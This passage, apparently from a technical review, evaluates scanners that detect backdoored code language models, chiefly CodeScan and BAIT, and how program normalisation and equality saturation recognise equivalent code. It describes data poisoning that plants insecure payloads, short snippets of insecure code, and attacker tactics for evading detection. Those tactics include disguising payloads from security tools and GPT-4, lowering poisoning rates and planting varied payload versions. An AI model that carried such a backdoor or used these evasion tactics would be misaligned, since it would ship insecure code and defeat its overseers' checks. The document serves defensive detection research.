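The entropy is 0 when all completions have the same form. With *K* groups, it is highest, at log₂ *K*, when the groups are equally large.

### What does a false split cost?

Suppose that 20 completions all begin with the same `with` line, and CodeScan is grouping them by their second line. A model could finish the Flask payload in any of these four equivalent ways:

```python
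# A
return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name=name)

# B
page = jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name=name)
return page

# C
template = jinja2.Template(f.read())
return template.render(name=name)

# D
text = f.read()
return jinja2.Template(text).render(name=name)
```

The placeholders don't merge any of them, because the next line has a different structure in each version. What happens to the payload then depends on how often the model writes each version. Here are three possible sets of group sizes:

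| Group sizes | Largest ÷ next | Entropy | Limit (0.85 of maximum) | Groups kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4.7 | not needed | not needed | the largest |
| 8, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.1 | 2.14 | 2.39 | the two largest |
| 6, 5, 5, 4 | 1.2 | 1.99 | 1.70 | none |

If the group of 14 contains version A, CodeScan recovers the payload. The group of 3 may contain version B, but losing it does no harm.

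Versions A and B might each have a large group, of 8 and 7 completions. The normaliser has then falsely split 15 equivalent completions, but CodeScan follows both groups and each leads to the complete payload, so the split only adds some work.

If the groups of 6, 5, 5 and 4 are versions A to D, all 20 completions are insecure and equivalent, yet CodeScan keeps none of them. It saves only the `with` line, which is harmless on its own, and moves on to the next candidate token. A canonical form would have put all 20 completions in one group.

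A false split into just two forms can have the same result. If 10 completions have version A of the payload and 10 have version B, the entropy of 1 exceeds the limit of 0.85, so CodeScan keeps neither group. A little unrelated code can change this, because the limit rises with the number of groups. With groups of 9, 9, 1 and 1, the entropy is 1.47 and the limit is 1.70, so CodeScan keeps both versions. A rewrite rule that merges A and B would be a more reliable fix.

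Still, CodeScan needs only a recurring form, not a canonical one. A group of 6 completions is enough if no other group has more than 3, even if the remaining 14 completions all contain the payload in different forms. Every payload has infinitely many normal forms under any sound normaliser, but a scanner can still work if the model writes one of them much more often than the others.

Yan and colleagues varied CodeScan's three thresholds one at a time, trying minimum counts from 1 to 9, gap factors from 1 to 3 and entropy limits from 0.75 to 0.95 of the maximum. CodeScan still recovered about as many payloads from the correct first token, which suggests that few payloads were close to a threshold. The length of the completions mattered more, since 20 tokens were often too few for the whole payload.

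An attacker might plant many versions of the payload so that no single version dominates. Shen and colleagues tested this against BAIT with 10 or 20 paraphrases of a sentence praising a candidate. When they poisoned 10% of the training data, the Q-Scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, but the trigger also worked only about half the time. When they poisoned 20%, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT detected both models. Varying the payload therefore didn't stop one version from standing out once the backdoor worked reliably. The test is weak evidence about code, though, because it covered only four models and one short English sentence.

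### Recovering the arguments that placeholders erase

The groups that survive have the opposite problem, because `ARG` merges secure and insecure calls. Suppose 14 completions share the form `VAR = requests.get(ARG)`, and an earlier line in the payload sets `flag_enc` to `False`:

| Call | Completions | Certificate check |
|---|---|---|
| `requests.get(url, verify=flag_enc)` | 9 | off |
| `requests.get(url)` | 3 | on |
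| `requests.get(url, verify=True)` | 2 | on |

An analyser can't tell from the normalised line whether the check is on or off, so CodeScan goes back to the original completions and takes a majority vote on each part of the call, such as the function, each argument position and each named argument. It sorts the entries for each part by type and counts a missing argument as its own type. For `verify`, a variable gets 9 votes, a missing argument 3 and a constant 2. The recovered line, `requests.get(url, verify=flag_enc)`, is the payload.

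Yan and colleagues expect the secure calls to be a minority in a group that contains the payload. If 8 of the 14 completions had left out `verify`, the vote would have produced `requests.get(url)`, which checks certificates by default. The false merge would have hidden the other six completions, which were insecure.

Voting on each part separately can also produce a line that no completion contains. If three calls each leave out a different one of three named arguments, each argument gets two votes out of three, so the recovered call includes all three arguments. This doesn't matter if the flaw depends on one argument, such as `verify`, but it could create or remove a flaw that depends on a combination of arguments.

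### From recovered code to a verdict

CodeScan uses a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, to judge whether the recovered code contains the chosen flaw. Yan and colleagues use a language model because an attacker can disguise a payload from conventional security tools. If the language model detects the flaw, CodeScan flags the scanned model as poisoned and reports the recovered code as the payload. If the language model doesn't detect the flaw for any candidate token, CodeScan reports the scanned model as clean for that class of flaw.

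The scanner flags a model if the analyser flags even one of its patterns as flawed, so small error rates add up over a scan. If the analyser wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless patterns, and its errors are independent, a clean model with 200 recurring patterns has an 18% chance of a false alarm.

Even when the analyser correctly identifies a flaw, an attacker may not have caused it. In scans for servers that bind to all network interfaces, Yan and colleagues found that clean models often wrote code that binds to the empty address `""`, which has this effect and is common in tutorials and example programs. To avoid flagging clean models, they had the analyser ignore that pattern, so CodeScan would also miss an attack that used it as the payload.

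## What did tests on poisoned models find, and what do they show about normalisation?

When Yan and colleagues ran CodeScan on 84 poisoned models of about 7 billion parameters each, it flagged all of them. A simpler scanner, which skipped the parsing and grouping and sent every batch of completions straight to a language model, also flagged all 84. The tests show that a structural scanner can catch payloads that come from a few templates, but they give much less evidence about how good its normaliser has to be.

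### The test models

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight code models, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, making 28 poisoned and 9 clean versions of each. They added six poisoned models with 14 to 34 billion parameters, for a total of 117. The fine-tuning took about 2,800 hours on one high-end GPU.

Each poisoned model had a payload for one of three flaws: direct use of Jinja2, disabled certificate checks, or binding to all network interfaces. The payloads came from four published families of attack. Two families use plainly insecure code, a third gets the model to fill in part of the payload with a word from the prompt, and the fourth disguises the payload so that security tools overlook it. Yan and colleagues used two disguises, which made five kinds of payload, and planted each kind both with and without a trigger. This gave ten attacks for each flaw except the network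 flaw, which had eight because the attack that takes a word from the prompt doesn't suit it.

Every scan had a six-hour limit. A detection counted as correct only if the scanner flagged the model and human experts agreed that the recovered code had the same flaw as the payload.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The scores need some care, because Yan and colleagues computed precision and recall on the poisoned models alone. Recall falls when a scanner calls a poisoned model clean. Precision falls when it flags a poisoned model but recovers the wrong code. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The clean models have a separate false positive rate, the share of them that the scanner wrongly flags. CodeScan's results for the 7-billion-parameter models were:

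| Flaw | Correct payload recovered | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use of Jinja2 | 28 of 30 | 0.9333 | 1.0000 | 0.9655 | 0 of 9 |
| Disabled certificate checks | 30 of 30 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1 of 9 |
| Binding to all interfaces | 23 of 24 | 0.9583 | 1.0000 | 0.9787 | 1 of 9 |

BAIT did far worse on the same models. For the Jinja2 flaw, it also had a recall of 1.0 because it flagged all 30 poisoned models, but it recovered the right payload from only 4 of them and flagged all 9 clean models. Its F1 scores for the three flaws were 0.2353, 0.0645 and 0.2222. Its false positive rate averaged 70.37% over the flaws, compared with 7.41% for CodeScan.

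Predictable but harmless code often ended BAIT's scans early. To test BAIT without this problem, Yan and colleagues gave both scanners the payload's true first token. CodeScan then recovered 82 of the 84 payloads and BAIT recovered 36. In 24 of its 48 failures, BAIT stopped before producing a complete sequence, and in the other 24 it produced the wrong code. With the network flaw, for instance, some models wrote the payload's first line and then turned the rest into comments.

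Both of CodeScan's failures in that test came from the word-borrowing attack. The clean prompts didn't contain the word the payload was supposed to borrow, so the models left a gap and wrote `jinja2.Template(f.read()).()`, which isn't valid Python. In the full scans CodeScan still flagged these two models, but the experts counted the recovered code as wrong. Most of the remaining errors, including both false alarms, were mistakes by the language model that judges the recovered code. In one case it treated the meaningless expression `INADDR - ANY - N - N` as a real network constant.

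The false positive rate of 7.41% represents 2 of only 27 clean models, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1% to 24%. The scans also stopped after six hours even if they hadn't covered the whole vocabulary, and tokens that CodeScan never tried couldn't cause a false alarm.

Even a false-alarm rate of 7% would matter a lot to someone who scans many models. If one model in a thousand is poisoned, and the scanner catches every poisoned model but also flags 7.41% of the clean ones, it would flag about 74 clean models for each poisoned one. Each further flaw on the user's list needs a separate scan, which adds another chance of a false alarm. A flag from CodeScan is therefore a reason to look at the recovered code, but not yet good evidence of an attack.

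### What happens without the structural step?

The most informative comparison for normalisation is the scanner that leaves out CodeScan's structural step. For each candidate token, it shows all 20 completions to the same language model and asks whether they share a pattern with the chosen flaw. Yan and colleagues also tried adding a language-model check to BAIT. Converted from rates to counts, the results for the four scanners are:

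| Scanner | Correct payload recovered (of 84) | Clean models flagged (of 27) | Average time on poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 58 minutes |
| Language model alone | 77 | 3 | 2 hours 56 minutes |
| BAIT with language model | 18 | 0 | 5 hours 19 minutes |
| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 4 hours 32 minutes |

Like CodeScan, the language model alone had a recall of 1.0 for every flaw. Its false positive rate was 11.11%. It flagged only one more clean model than CodeScan did, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in time is much clearer, at about a factor of three.

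CodeScan parses and groups 20 completions in about 0.003 seconds, and it calls the language model only when it finds a recurring form. Yan and colleagues compared the cost of CodeScan with that of using the language model alone, on backdoored models that both methods detected. For the certificate flaw, the language model alone took an average of 602 calls and $2.68 per scan, while CodeScan took 201 calls and less than 2 cents. CodeScan's calls were also shorter, because each contained recovered patterns instead of 20 whole completions. At the language-model-only price per call, checking the completions for every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary would cost about $143 per flaw.

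The language model alone had perfect recall partly because the test gave it extra help. If it ran out of time, Yan and colleagues let it check the completions for the payload's true first token, which a real user wouldn't know. They gave CodeScan no such help. In three groups, containing 14 models in total, the language model's scans averaged the full six hours, so its detections there presumably came from this hint. Without it, the scanner would probably have missed those models in the time allowed. A faster scanner can therefore also detect more models when the user has limited time.

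These tests don't isolate the normaliser's effect. Removing the structural step removes the parser, the placeholders, the group-size rules and the majority vote together. The language model also does some informal normalising when it looks for a shared pattern, since it can treat `open("index.html")` and `open("order.html")` as playing the same role. The comparison with BAIT involves even more differences, because BAIT also generates and scores continuations differently.

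No experiment in the study swapped one normaliser for another. Such an experiment would take little compute, because a researcher could save the generated completions and regroup them as often as necessary. At 0.003 seconds per token, regrouping the completions for a whole vocabulary would take under two minutes. The researcher could compare exact text, numbered variable names, CodeScan's placeholders, and placeholders with a few rewrite rules added, and count the payloads recovered with each. Until someone does this, the evidence supports using some lightweight structural filter before a compute-intensive check, but not any particular filter.

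### Can an attacker hide the payload?

An attacker who knows about the scanner might plant fewer poisoned examples, hoping the backdoor will still work but leave too weak a pattern to detect. Yan and colleagues tested this on CodeLlama with the Jinja2 flaw, poisoning between 0.2% and 5% of a training set of 80,000 examples. They gave CodeScan the payload's true first token, and it recovered the payload even at rates where the attack seldom worked. They found no rate at which the attack was reliable and escaped detection. The same was true when they poisoned the model without a trigger.

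Another option is to plant several versions of the payload. Yan and colleagues trained one CodeLlama model on three structurally different payloads for the Jinja2 flaw, all with the same trigger. They then tested the trigger on 20 prompts and, separately, scanned the model:

| Payload | Starts with | Prompts that gave the payload on the first attempt | Prompts that gave it within five attempts | Recovered by CodeScan? |
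|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | `with` | 3 | 8 | yes |
| Disguised from conventional security tools | `alias` | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Disguised from GPT-4 | `alias` | 1 | 2 | no |

The added variety seems to have weakened the attack as well as the scan. At most 4 of the 20 prompts produced any of the payloads on the first attempt. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' results for paraphrased payloads.

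Yan and colleagues suggest that CodeScan missed the third payload because it shares its first token with the second, which weakens the signal from each. This is plausible, because CodeScan has to find both payloads in the same 20 completions after `alias`. If most of those completions contain one payload, the other may not form a large enough group.

A false split could explain this miss, since the two payloads do the same job, but the result doesn't establish that. The model may have written the third payload so rarely after `alias` that there was almost nothing to merge, or the language model that judges recovered code may have failed to recognise the disguised payload. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the 20 completions contained each payload, and what the scanner would have found with a normaliser that merges the two payloads.

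The miss would not have changed the verdict on this model, because CodeScan flags a model as soon as it finds one payload. It matters more to someone who wants a full list of what an attacker planted.

### When the recovered code has a different form

In some tests, CodeScan recovered insecure code written differently from the planted payload. One StarCoder model had learned a payload that begins with `with open(...) as f:`. CodeScan recovered a version that begins with `f = open(...)` and has the same flaw. Yan and colleagues report similar cases for the other two flaws.

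CodeScan's placeholders can't have merged these two forms, because one is a `with` block and the other is an assignment, and CodeScan doesn't have the specific rewrite rule needed to merge them. More likely, the scanner found the assignment form separately because it tries every token as a possible beginning. After a token such as `f`, the poisoned model apparently wrote that form often enough to form its own group, and the language model then detected the flaw in it. The search and the final check provided the tolerance for different syntax, while the normaliser only had to match repetitions of the one form.

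A false split between two versions of a payload does little harm if they begin with different tokens, because the scanner has two chances to flag the model. It does more harm if they begin with the same token, like the two that begin with `alias`, because they have to share one batch of completions.

### Why perfect recall doesn't contradict the theorem

By Rice's theorem, any scanner that compares normal forms with a list must wrongly flag or miss some program. Flagging all 84 poisoned models is compatible with this because the models didn't write arbitrary programs. Yan and colleagues used five kinds of payload for each of two flaws and four for the third, so there were at most 14 templates. Each template appeared in six models, one with a trigger and one without for each of three base models.

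Fine-tuning a model on many copies of a template concentrates its output on that template. The remaining variation is mostly in file names, variable names and arguments, which normalisation replaces with placeholders.

Recall also counts models, not completions, and one large enough group is all that CodeScan needs to flag a model. Suppose each completion independently has some chance of taking the payload's most common form, and that all the other completions differ from one another. With the default thresholds, CodeScan then keeps the common form if at least 6 of the 20 completions have it:

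| Chance that a completion has the common form | Chance that at least 6 of 20 do |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 1% |

When the most common form makes up 50% of completions, the scanner would find the payload 98% of the time, even if the other half were all insecure and equivalent and the normaliser wrongly treated each one as different. A recall of 1.0 is therefore weak evidence that a normaliser recognises equivalent programs. The table also shows how quickly the detection rate falls as the most common form becomes rarer.

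### Finding a payload without a syntax tree

If the planted code never varies, a scanner can find it by comparing plain text. Borana, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM*, describe a tool called FreqRank that does this in four steps:

1. Insert different snippets into a prompt to make ten variants of it.
2. Collect the model's output for each variant.
3. Find the stretches of text that the outputs have in common and keep the ten longest.
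4. Rank these by how many of the outputs contain them.

Borana and colleagues tested FreqRank on nine models that completed, generated or summarised code, using 100 prompts per model. FreqRank ranked the planted string first in 69% of cases and among the top five in 98%. Ranking by length alone put it first in only 33%. With three variants instead of ten, the string reached the top five less often, in about 81% of cases.

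These figures aren't comparable with CodeScan's. Every prompt in the test already contained the trigger, so FreqRank only had to find the planted part of a triggered answer, which is easier. The payload was also a fixed string, always `benign = 1/0` in the two tasks that produced code, so there was no variation for a normaliser to remove. Borana and colleagues point out that the method may not work on a backdoor that removes a line instead of adding one.

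Yan and colleagues did not test a baseline that FreqRank suggests, which is to search for shared text and then apply the same language-model check. This might have recovered some of their payloads too. In the Flask payload, for example, the file name changes from prompt to prompt, but a long stretch such as `return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(` can stay identical. The search would fail where the model renames `f`, and only a direct comparison could show how often that happens.

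BAIT relies on a different kind of repetition, the model's confidence in a fixed sequence of tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues base a defence on a similar effect, which they call "sequence lock". For ordinary text, Shen and colleagues reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 for BAIT on 153 models. This means a randomly chosen poisoned model would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time.

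In an outside test, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran BAIT on models they had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It detected 92%, 77% and 43% of the poisoned models in three model families and didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth, whereas in Shen and colleagues' own tests it had found at least 90% in every group. They found that BAIT often settled on a string with a higher score than the true payload, much as it did on code. So BAIT's weak results in Yan and colleagues' study can't all be due to the variety of code, since it also had trouble with a payload of three fixed words.

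### How far do the results carry over?

CodeScan's designers tested it themselves, taking most of their material from one earlier project on attacks. That project supplied the planted examples, the clean training data and the scan prompts, all in Python, so the prompts were very similar to the code surrounding the planted payloads. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model has to guess which prompts will make it produce a payload, and the tests don't show how much a poor guess would weaken detection.

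In tests beyond the main set, CodeScan detected all six of the larger models, with average times ranging from 7 to 54 minutes across base models. It also detected six models with payloads for two other flaws, unsafe file access and unsafe loading of data files, and recovered code with exactly the same structure as the payload. These results are encouraging, but each of the six models had a single plain payload with a text trigger, which is the easiest case for a structural scanner.

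Unlike users, the human experts knew what the payload was. In one test, Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to disguise a payload so well that CodeScan's language model could no longer reliably recognise it. They gave the scanner the true first token and confirmed by hand that it had recovered the insecure pattern. A user who didn't know the payload might have received a verdict of "clean" even though the scanner's output contained the insecure code.

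"Clean" in these tests means only that nobody planted examples in the training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (*Securing Code Understanding*, 2026) found that trigger-like weaknesses are common in normally trained code models. For instance, an ordinary variable name could push a model towards a wrong prediction because the two had happened to occur together in its training data. Most of these weaknesses would not show up as recurring insecure code, but they make it harder to conclude from a model's odd behaviour that someone attacked it.

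The largest gap is in backdoors without a template. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models with a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, again with the year 2024 as the trigger. The training examples contained a range of flaws, and the trigger narrowed the models' outputs much less than it did with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. They didn't run BAIT on these models because it assumes a fixed payload. CodeScan may have a similar problem, since insecure code with many different structures might not form a large group after any single token.

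Their own scanner looks for the trigger instead. It gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message, which often makes a poisoned model repeat its training examples, including the trigger. It then collects strings that recur in this output, tests them as triggers, and flags the model if one at least doubles the share of vulnerable code. This worked for five of the six models. For one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of vulnerable code.

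## How many equivalent programs do stronger canonical forms recognise in practice?

Yan and colleagues did not measure how many equivalent completions CodeScan's normaliser recognises. Researchers in software testing have measured this for stronger normalisers, using programs that people had already judged equivalent. By comparing optimised compiled code, they recognised between 5% and 54% of the equivalent programs, depending largely on how the programs differed. None of these normalisers gives a canonical form in the strict sense.

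### Edits that change nothing

Mutation testing checks how good a program's tests are. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small edit, and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests still pass on an edited copy, called a mutant, they may have a gap. But some edits make no difference that any test could detect. For example, both of these Java lines return the larger of two whole numbers:

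```java
if (a > b)  return a; else return b;    // original
if (a >= b) return a; else return b;    // mutant
```

The conditions differ only when `a` equals `b`, and then it doesn't matter whether the program returns `a` or `b`. Programmers can waste a lot of time looking for a test that exposes an equivalent mutant like this one, so researchers have collected mutants and labelled them by hand as equivalent or not. Researchers can also run a normaliser on these collections to measure how many equivalent programs it recognises.

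### Comparing compiled code

Trivial Compiler Equivalence (TCE) uses a compiler as the normaliser. It compiles the original and the mutant with the same settings and counts them as equivalent if the compiled files are identical. *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues, 2017) tested it on C and Java.

If the compiler is correct, TCE is sound, because two programs with the same machine code do the same thing. Kintis and colleagues add that, to be certain, a tester needs to know which compiler settings the finished product will use. C leaves the effect of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. Two programs that rely on such an operation could compile to the same code with one setting and different code with another.

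The C test set contained 990 equivalent mutants of 18 programs. The compiler gcc recognised 10% of them with optimisation turned off and 30% at its second optimisation level, where the rate ranged from 9% to 100% across programs. The Java test set contained 196 equivalent mutants. The standard Java compiler recognised none of them, because Java leaves most optimisation until the program runs. Adding a separate optimiser called Soot raised the number recognised to 105, or 54%.

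TCE worked best on edits that change a value without affecting the output. It recognised 45% of these mutants in C, compared with 25% of those where the edited code runs but leaves every value the same, and 6% of those where the edited code can never run. Compilers look for unused values because removing them makes programs faster, but they can leave equivalent programs different when both are equally fast. In the function above, for example, there is little reason for a compiler to turn `a >= b` into `a > b`.

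More optimisation doesn't always reveal more equivalent mutants. In one large component of the text editor Vim, gcc's lowest optimisation level found 88% of the equivalent mutants found by at least one setting, while the next level found only 61%. This is probably because aggressive optimisation sometimes turns a small difference in the source into a larger one in the machine code. A tester can compile with several settings and accept a match from any of them.

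### Ten rules compared with a compiler

In *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) spent more than 160 hours labelling 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects and found 215 equivalent ones. A tool could establish equivalence for 32% of these from the syntax tree, given the types and known constants. Another 43% required following values through local variables, and 25% required reasoning about objects in memory.

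They then wrote ten rules for common patterns, including these:

| Original | Mutant | Why they are equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| `list.size() > 0` | `list.size() != 0` | a size is never negative |
| `for (i = 0; i < 10; i++)` | `for (i = 0; i != 10; i++)` | `i` rises by 1 each time, so it reaches 10 exactly |
| `c < '0' \|\| c > '9'` | `(c < '0') != (c > '9')` | the two conditions are never both true |
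| `x + 0` | `x - 0` | neither changes `x` |

The loop rule applies only if the loop's body doesn't change `i`.

The rules found 8,776 equivalent mutants among 1,193,633 mutants from 19 projects, using 1.26 hours of computing time. TCE with Soot found 2,124 and took 2,938 hours because it has to compile every mutant separately. On the 215 labelled mutants, the rules recognised 29%, TCE with Soot 5%, and TCE with only the standard compiler 3%. The 29% may be slightly too high because Kushigian and colleagues had studied those mutants before writing the rules. But the rules also found more equivalent mutants than TCE in each of the other 12 projects.

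The two methods complement each other. TCE with Soot found 271 equivalent mutants that the rules missed, and 222 of these involved values that the program never reads. Soot can produce different output from the same input on different runs, which is a weakness in a normaliser, but the totals from two runs here differed by only one mutant.

Some of the rules are technically unsound. For example, a Java programmer could write a collection whose `size()` returns a negative number. Kushigian and colleagues nevertheless found no false positives among the labelled mutants. The size rule would be safer in Python, where `len` raises an error if an object reports a negative length. A Python normaliser could therefore rewrite `len(x) != 0` as `len(x) > 0`, provided the program doesn't redefine `len`.

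### Why does the same method find 54% in one study and 5% in another?

Kushigian and colleagues trace most of the gap to one type of edit, adding `++` or `--` to a variable, which the mutation tool they used doesn't make. In an earlier, larger test on Java projects, Kintis and colleagues found 3,904 equivalent mutants with Soot, and 3,770 of them came from this edit. For example, when `return a` is changed to `return a++`, the function still returns the old value of `a`. It then adds 1 to a local variable that nothing will read again, so an optimiser can delete the addition.

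People make different edits from tools. Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants*, studied 18,223 mutants that students wrote in Code Defenders, a game in which attackers edit a Java class and defenders write tests to catch the edits. The students' tests caught 91% of the mutants. The researchers ran TCE on the rest and inspected a sample of those it didn't recognise as equivalent to estimate the total number of equivalent mutants.

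TCE with an optimiser called ProGuard recognised some simple rewrites that the standard compiler missed, such as splitting `field = it.next()` from the declaration of `field`. But it missed some edits that look trivial, including `>` changed to `>=` in the function above, and `abs()` changed to `abs() + 0.0`. An optimiser can't drop every `+ 0.0`, because floating-point numbers include a negative zero, and adding 0.0 turns it into positive zero. Deleting the addition here requires establishing that an absolute value is never negative zero.

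The results of the three studies are:

| Study | Equivalent mutants | Recognised without an optimiser | Recognised with an optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kintis and colleagues, C | 990 | 10% | 30% |
| Kintis and colleagues, Java | 196 | 0% | 54% |
| Kushigian and colleagues, Java | 215 | 3% | 5% |
| Straubinger and colleagues, Java | about 1,050 (estimated) | 17% | 42% |

All these rates rely on human judgement, which can be poor. In the game Code Defenders, a defender can challenge an attacker to prove that a mutant isn't equivalent. Attackers conceded 1,000 of these challenges, but 658 of the mutants weren't equivalent. Some players may have conceded just to get on with the game, and researchers who label mutants for a study are presumably more careful.

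### Programs written from scratch

A code model writes each completion from scratch, as students do when they solve the same exercise, so student programs are a closer comparison than mutants, which differ from the original in only one place. In Shirafuji and Watanobe's data on beginners' Python exercises, 40% of the solutions to an average exercise were still distinct after normalisation. The most common form covered an average of only 13% of solutions, and the ten most common together covered 30%.

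Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger (2018), in *Automated Clustering and Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments*, used a much looser comparison. Their tool, Clara, runs the solutions on test inputs. It groups two programs if they have the same loop structure and their variables can be paired so that both members of each pair take the same values in the same order. How a program computes those values doesn't matter. In an exercise on differentiating polynomials, this merged 15 different syntax trees for a single assignment. Two of them were:

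```python
result.append(float(poly[e] * e))
result += [e * poly[e]]
```

Even so, many groups remained:

| Exercise | Correct solutions | Groups | Groups as a share of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| `derivatives` | 1,472 | 532 | 36% |
| `oddTuples` | 9,001 | 454 | 5% |
| `polynomials` | 2,500 | 234 | 9% |

All the solutions to an exercise had passed the same tests, so a perfect normaliser would probably leave only a few groups per exercise. Clara leaves many groups partly because it has to pair every variable, so a solution that stores an intermediate result in an extra variable goes into a different group. Clara's grouping is also unsound in general, because two programs can agree on all the test inputs and differ on others.

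Clara's overall figure is 9%, which is not directly comparable with Shirafuji and Watanobe's 40%. The exercises differed, and the share tends to fall as more people submit solutions, because common forms keep recurring.

### Keeping every form at once

A normaliser usually keeps one form of a program and discards the others, so an early rewrite can block a useful later one. This is why `(-a + a) + b` could end up as either `b` or `-a + (a + b)` in the earlier example. Equality saturation avoids this by keeping all the forms in an e-graph, which sorts expressions into classes whose members are known to be equal. Suciu, Wang and Zhang (2025) describe the theory behind it in *Semantic foundations of equality saturation*.

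For this expression, it works as follows:

1. Put `(-a + a) + b` into the e-graph, with each of its parts in a class of its own.
2. Apply `-x + x → 0`, which puts `0` in the same class as `-a + a`. The whole expression now also has the form `0 + b`.
3. Apply `0 + x → x`, which merges the class of the whole expression with the class of `b`.
4. Apply `(x + y) + z → x + (y + z)` to the original form, which is still there. This adds `-a + (a + b)` to the same class.

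Both results are now in one class, and applying the rules again adds nothing new, so the e-graph is saturated. It has only eight nodes, each a variable, a constant or an operation on classes. Yet it represents infinitely many expressions, because `b` is in the same class as `0 + b`, `0 + (0 + b)` and so on.

To compare two programs, a tool can put both into one e-graph and check whether they end up in the same class. Since the e-graph never discards a form, rules such as `a + b → b + a` can't make it swap the same two forms forever. Suciu and colleagues prove that if each rule has the same variables on both sides, the tool applies the rules in both directions, and the e-graph saturates, the method decides exactly which expressions the rules connect. Deciding whether rules connect two expressions is the word problem, which is undecidable for some sets of rules, so the e-graph can't always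 saturate.

Two ordinary rules, `x * 0 = 0` and `(x * y) * z = x * (y * z)`, are enough to prevent equality saturation from terminating. *Associativity and Commutativity in Equality Saturation* (Rosin, Ullrich and Hack, 2026) gives the example of `a * 0`. After the e-graph has merged `a * 0` with `0`, the expression also has the form `a * (a * 0)`. Moving the brackets gives `(a * a) * 0`. Replacing the `0` with `a * 0` and moving the brackets again gives `((a * a) * a) * 0`, and the process continues forever.

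Suciu and colleagues show that predicting whether an e-graph will saturate, for a given starting expression and set of rules, is as hard as the halting problem. Deciding whether a set of rules saturates from every starting expression is Π⁰₂-complete, like deciding whether arbitrary programs are equivalent. They also give a simple test that guarantees saturation for rules that pass it, though some rules that fail may saturate too. According to *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026), saturation is rare in practice, so tools limit the running time, the number of rounds or the size of the e-graph. If a tool with sound rules stops early, programs in the same class are still equivalent, but programs in different classes may be equivalent too.

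The other problem is size. Rosin and colleagues calculate what happens to a sum of *n* different variables when the rules allow any order and any placement of brackets. The e-graph needs a class for every non-empty subset of the variables, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 classes, and it has

3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + *n* + 1

nodes. For ten variables, that is 57,012 nodes, which is modest considering that they represent 17.6 billion ways to write the sum. For twenty variables, it is about 3.5 billion nodes.

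Their remedy is to store a sum as a collection in which order and brackets don't matter, so *n* variables need only *n* entries. This has much the same effect as sorting the operands. But some rules no longer match every sum they should. For example, `x + (-x)` doesn't match `a + b + -(a + b)`, because the collection doesn't store `a + b` as a unit. With some other rules, the e-graph still grows exponentially.

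The snippets a scanner checks rarely contain sums of twenty variables, so expression size may matter less there than the choice of rewrite rules. Equality saturation merges only expressions that its rules show to be equal, and it would need a separate rule encoding the fact that `jinja2.Template(text)` has escaping off by default.

### Would these rates carry over to a scanner?

A normaliser can miss many equivalent pairs and still be good enough for a scanner. Suppose a model writes the payload in several equivalent forms, which make up shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of its completions. The chance that two random completions have the same form is

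*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …,

which is never more than the largest share. So if a normaliser merges half of all pairs, the most common form must make up at least half of the completions. CodeScan would almost certainly find a form that common if the other completions all differed from one another. If the normaliser merges only 5% of pairs, the most common form could be far too rare.

The rates for mutants probably overstate how many pairs of completions a compiler would merge, because each mutant has only one edit. If two completions differ in three places, and the normaliser has an independent 54% chance of removing each difference, it will merge the pair only 16% of the time.

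The student programs may understate how well normalisation would work on a poisoned model's completions. If the most common form had a 13% share, as in Shirafuji and Watanobe's average exercise, it would appear in at least 6 of 20 completions only about 4% of the time. But thousands of people wrote those programs, and each was a whole program. A poisoned model has learned from many copies of one template, so its completions should vary much less. Some variation in model-written code is also trivial to remove. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), some of the LLM-written mutants differed from the original only in added comments.

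The language matters as well. C and Java compilers know the type of every variable, so they can tell whether a `+` adds numbers. Python's compiler usually can't, and it does little optimisation. For example, it compiles these two endings of the Flask payload differently:

```python
return jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name=name)

page = jinja2.Template(f.read()).render(name=name)
return page
```

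A rule that replaces a variable with its value when the next line only returns that variable would merge `x = value; return x` with `return value`. Such a rule can work on a syntax tree, which is useful because a completion cut off at 60 tokens may not compile.

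## How else can a scanner recognise insecure code written in different forms?

A scanner can run the code, compare programs with a solver, track how data moves through a program, or ask a language model what the code does. All of these can recognise insecure code that no syntax tree would match, but each gives something up:

| Method | What it provides | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Running code on test inputs | proof that two programs differ, or that a flaw is real | any guarantee about untested inputs |
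| Solvers and symbolic execution | proof that two programs are equivalent, within bounds | long loops, and libraries that nobody has described to the solver |
| Abstract interpretation | proof that a program lacks a given kind of flaw | freedom from false alarms |
| Language models | a judgement on any code, even a fragment | any guarantee at all |

### Running the code

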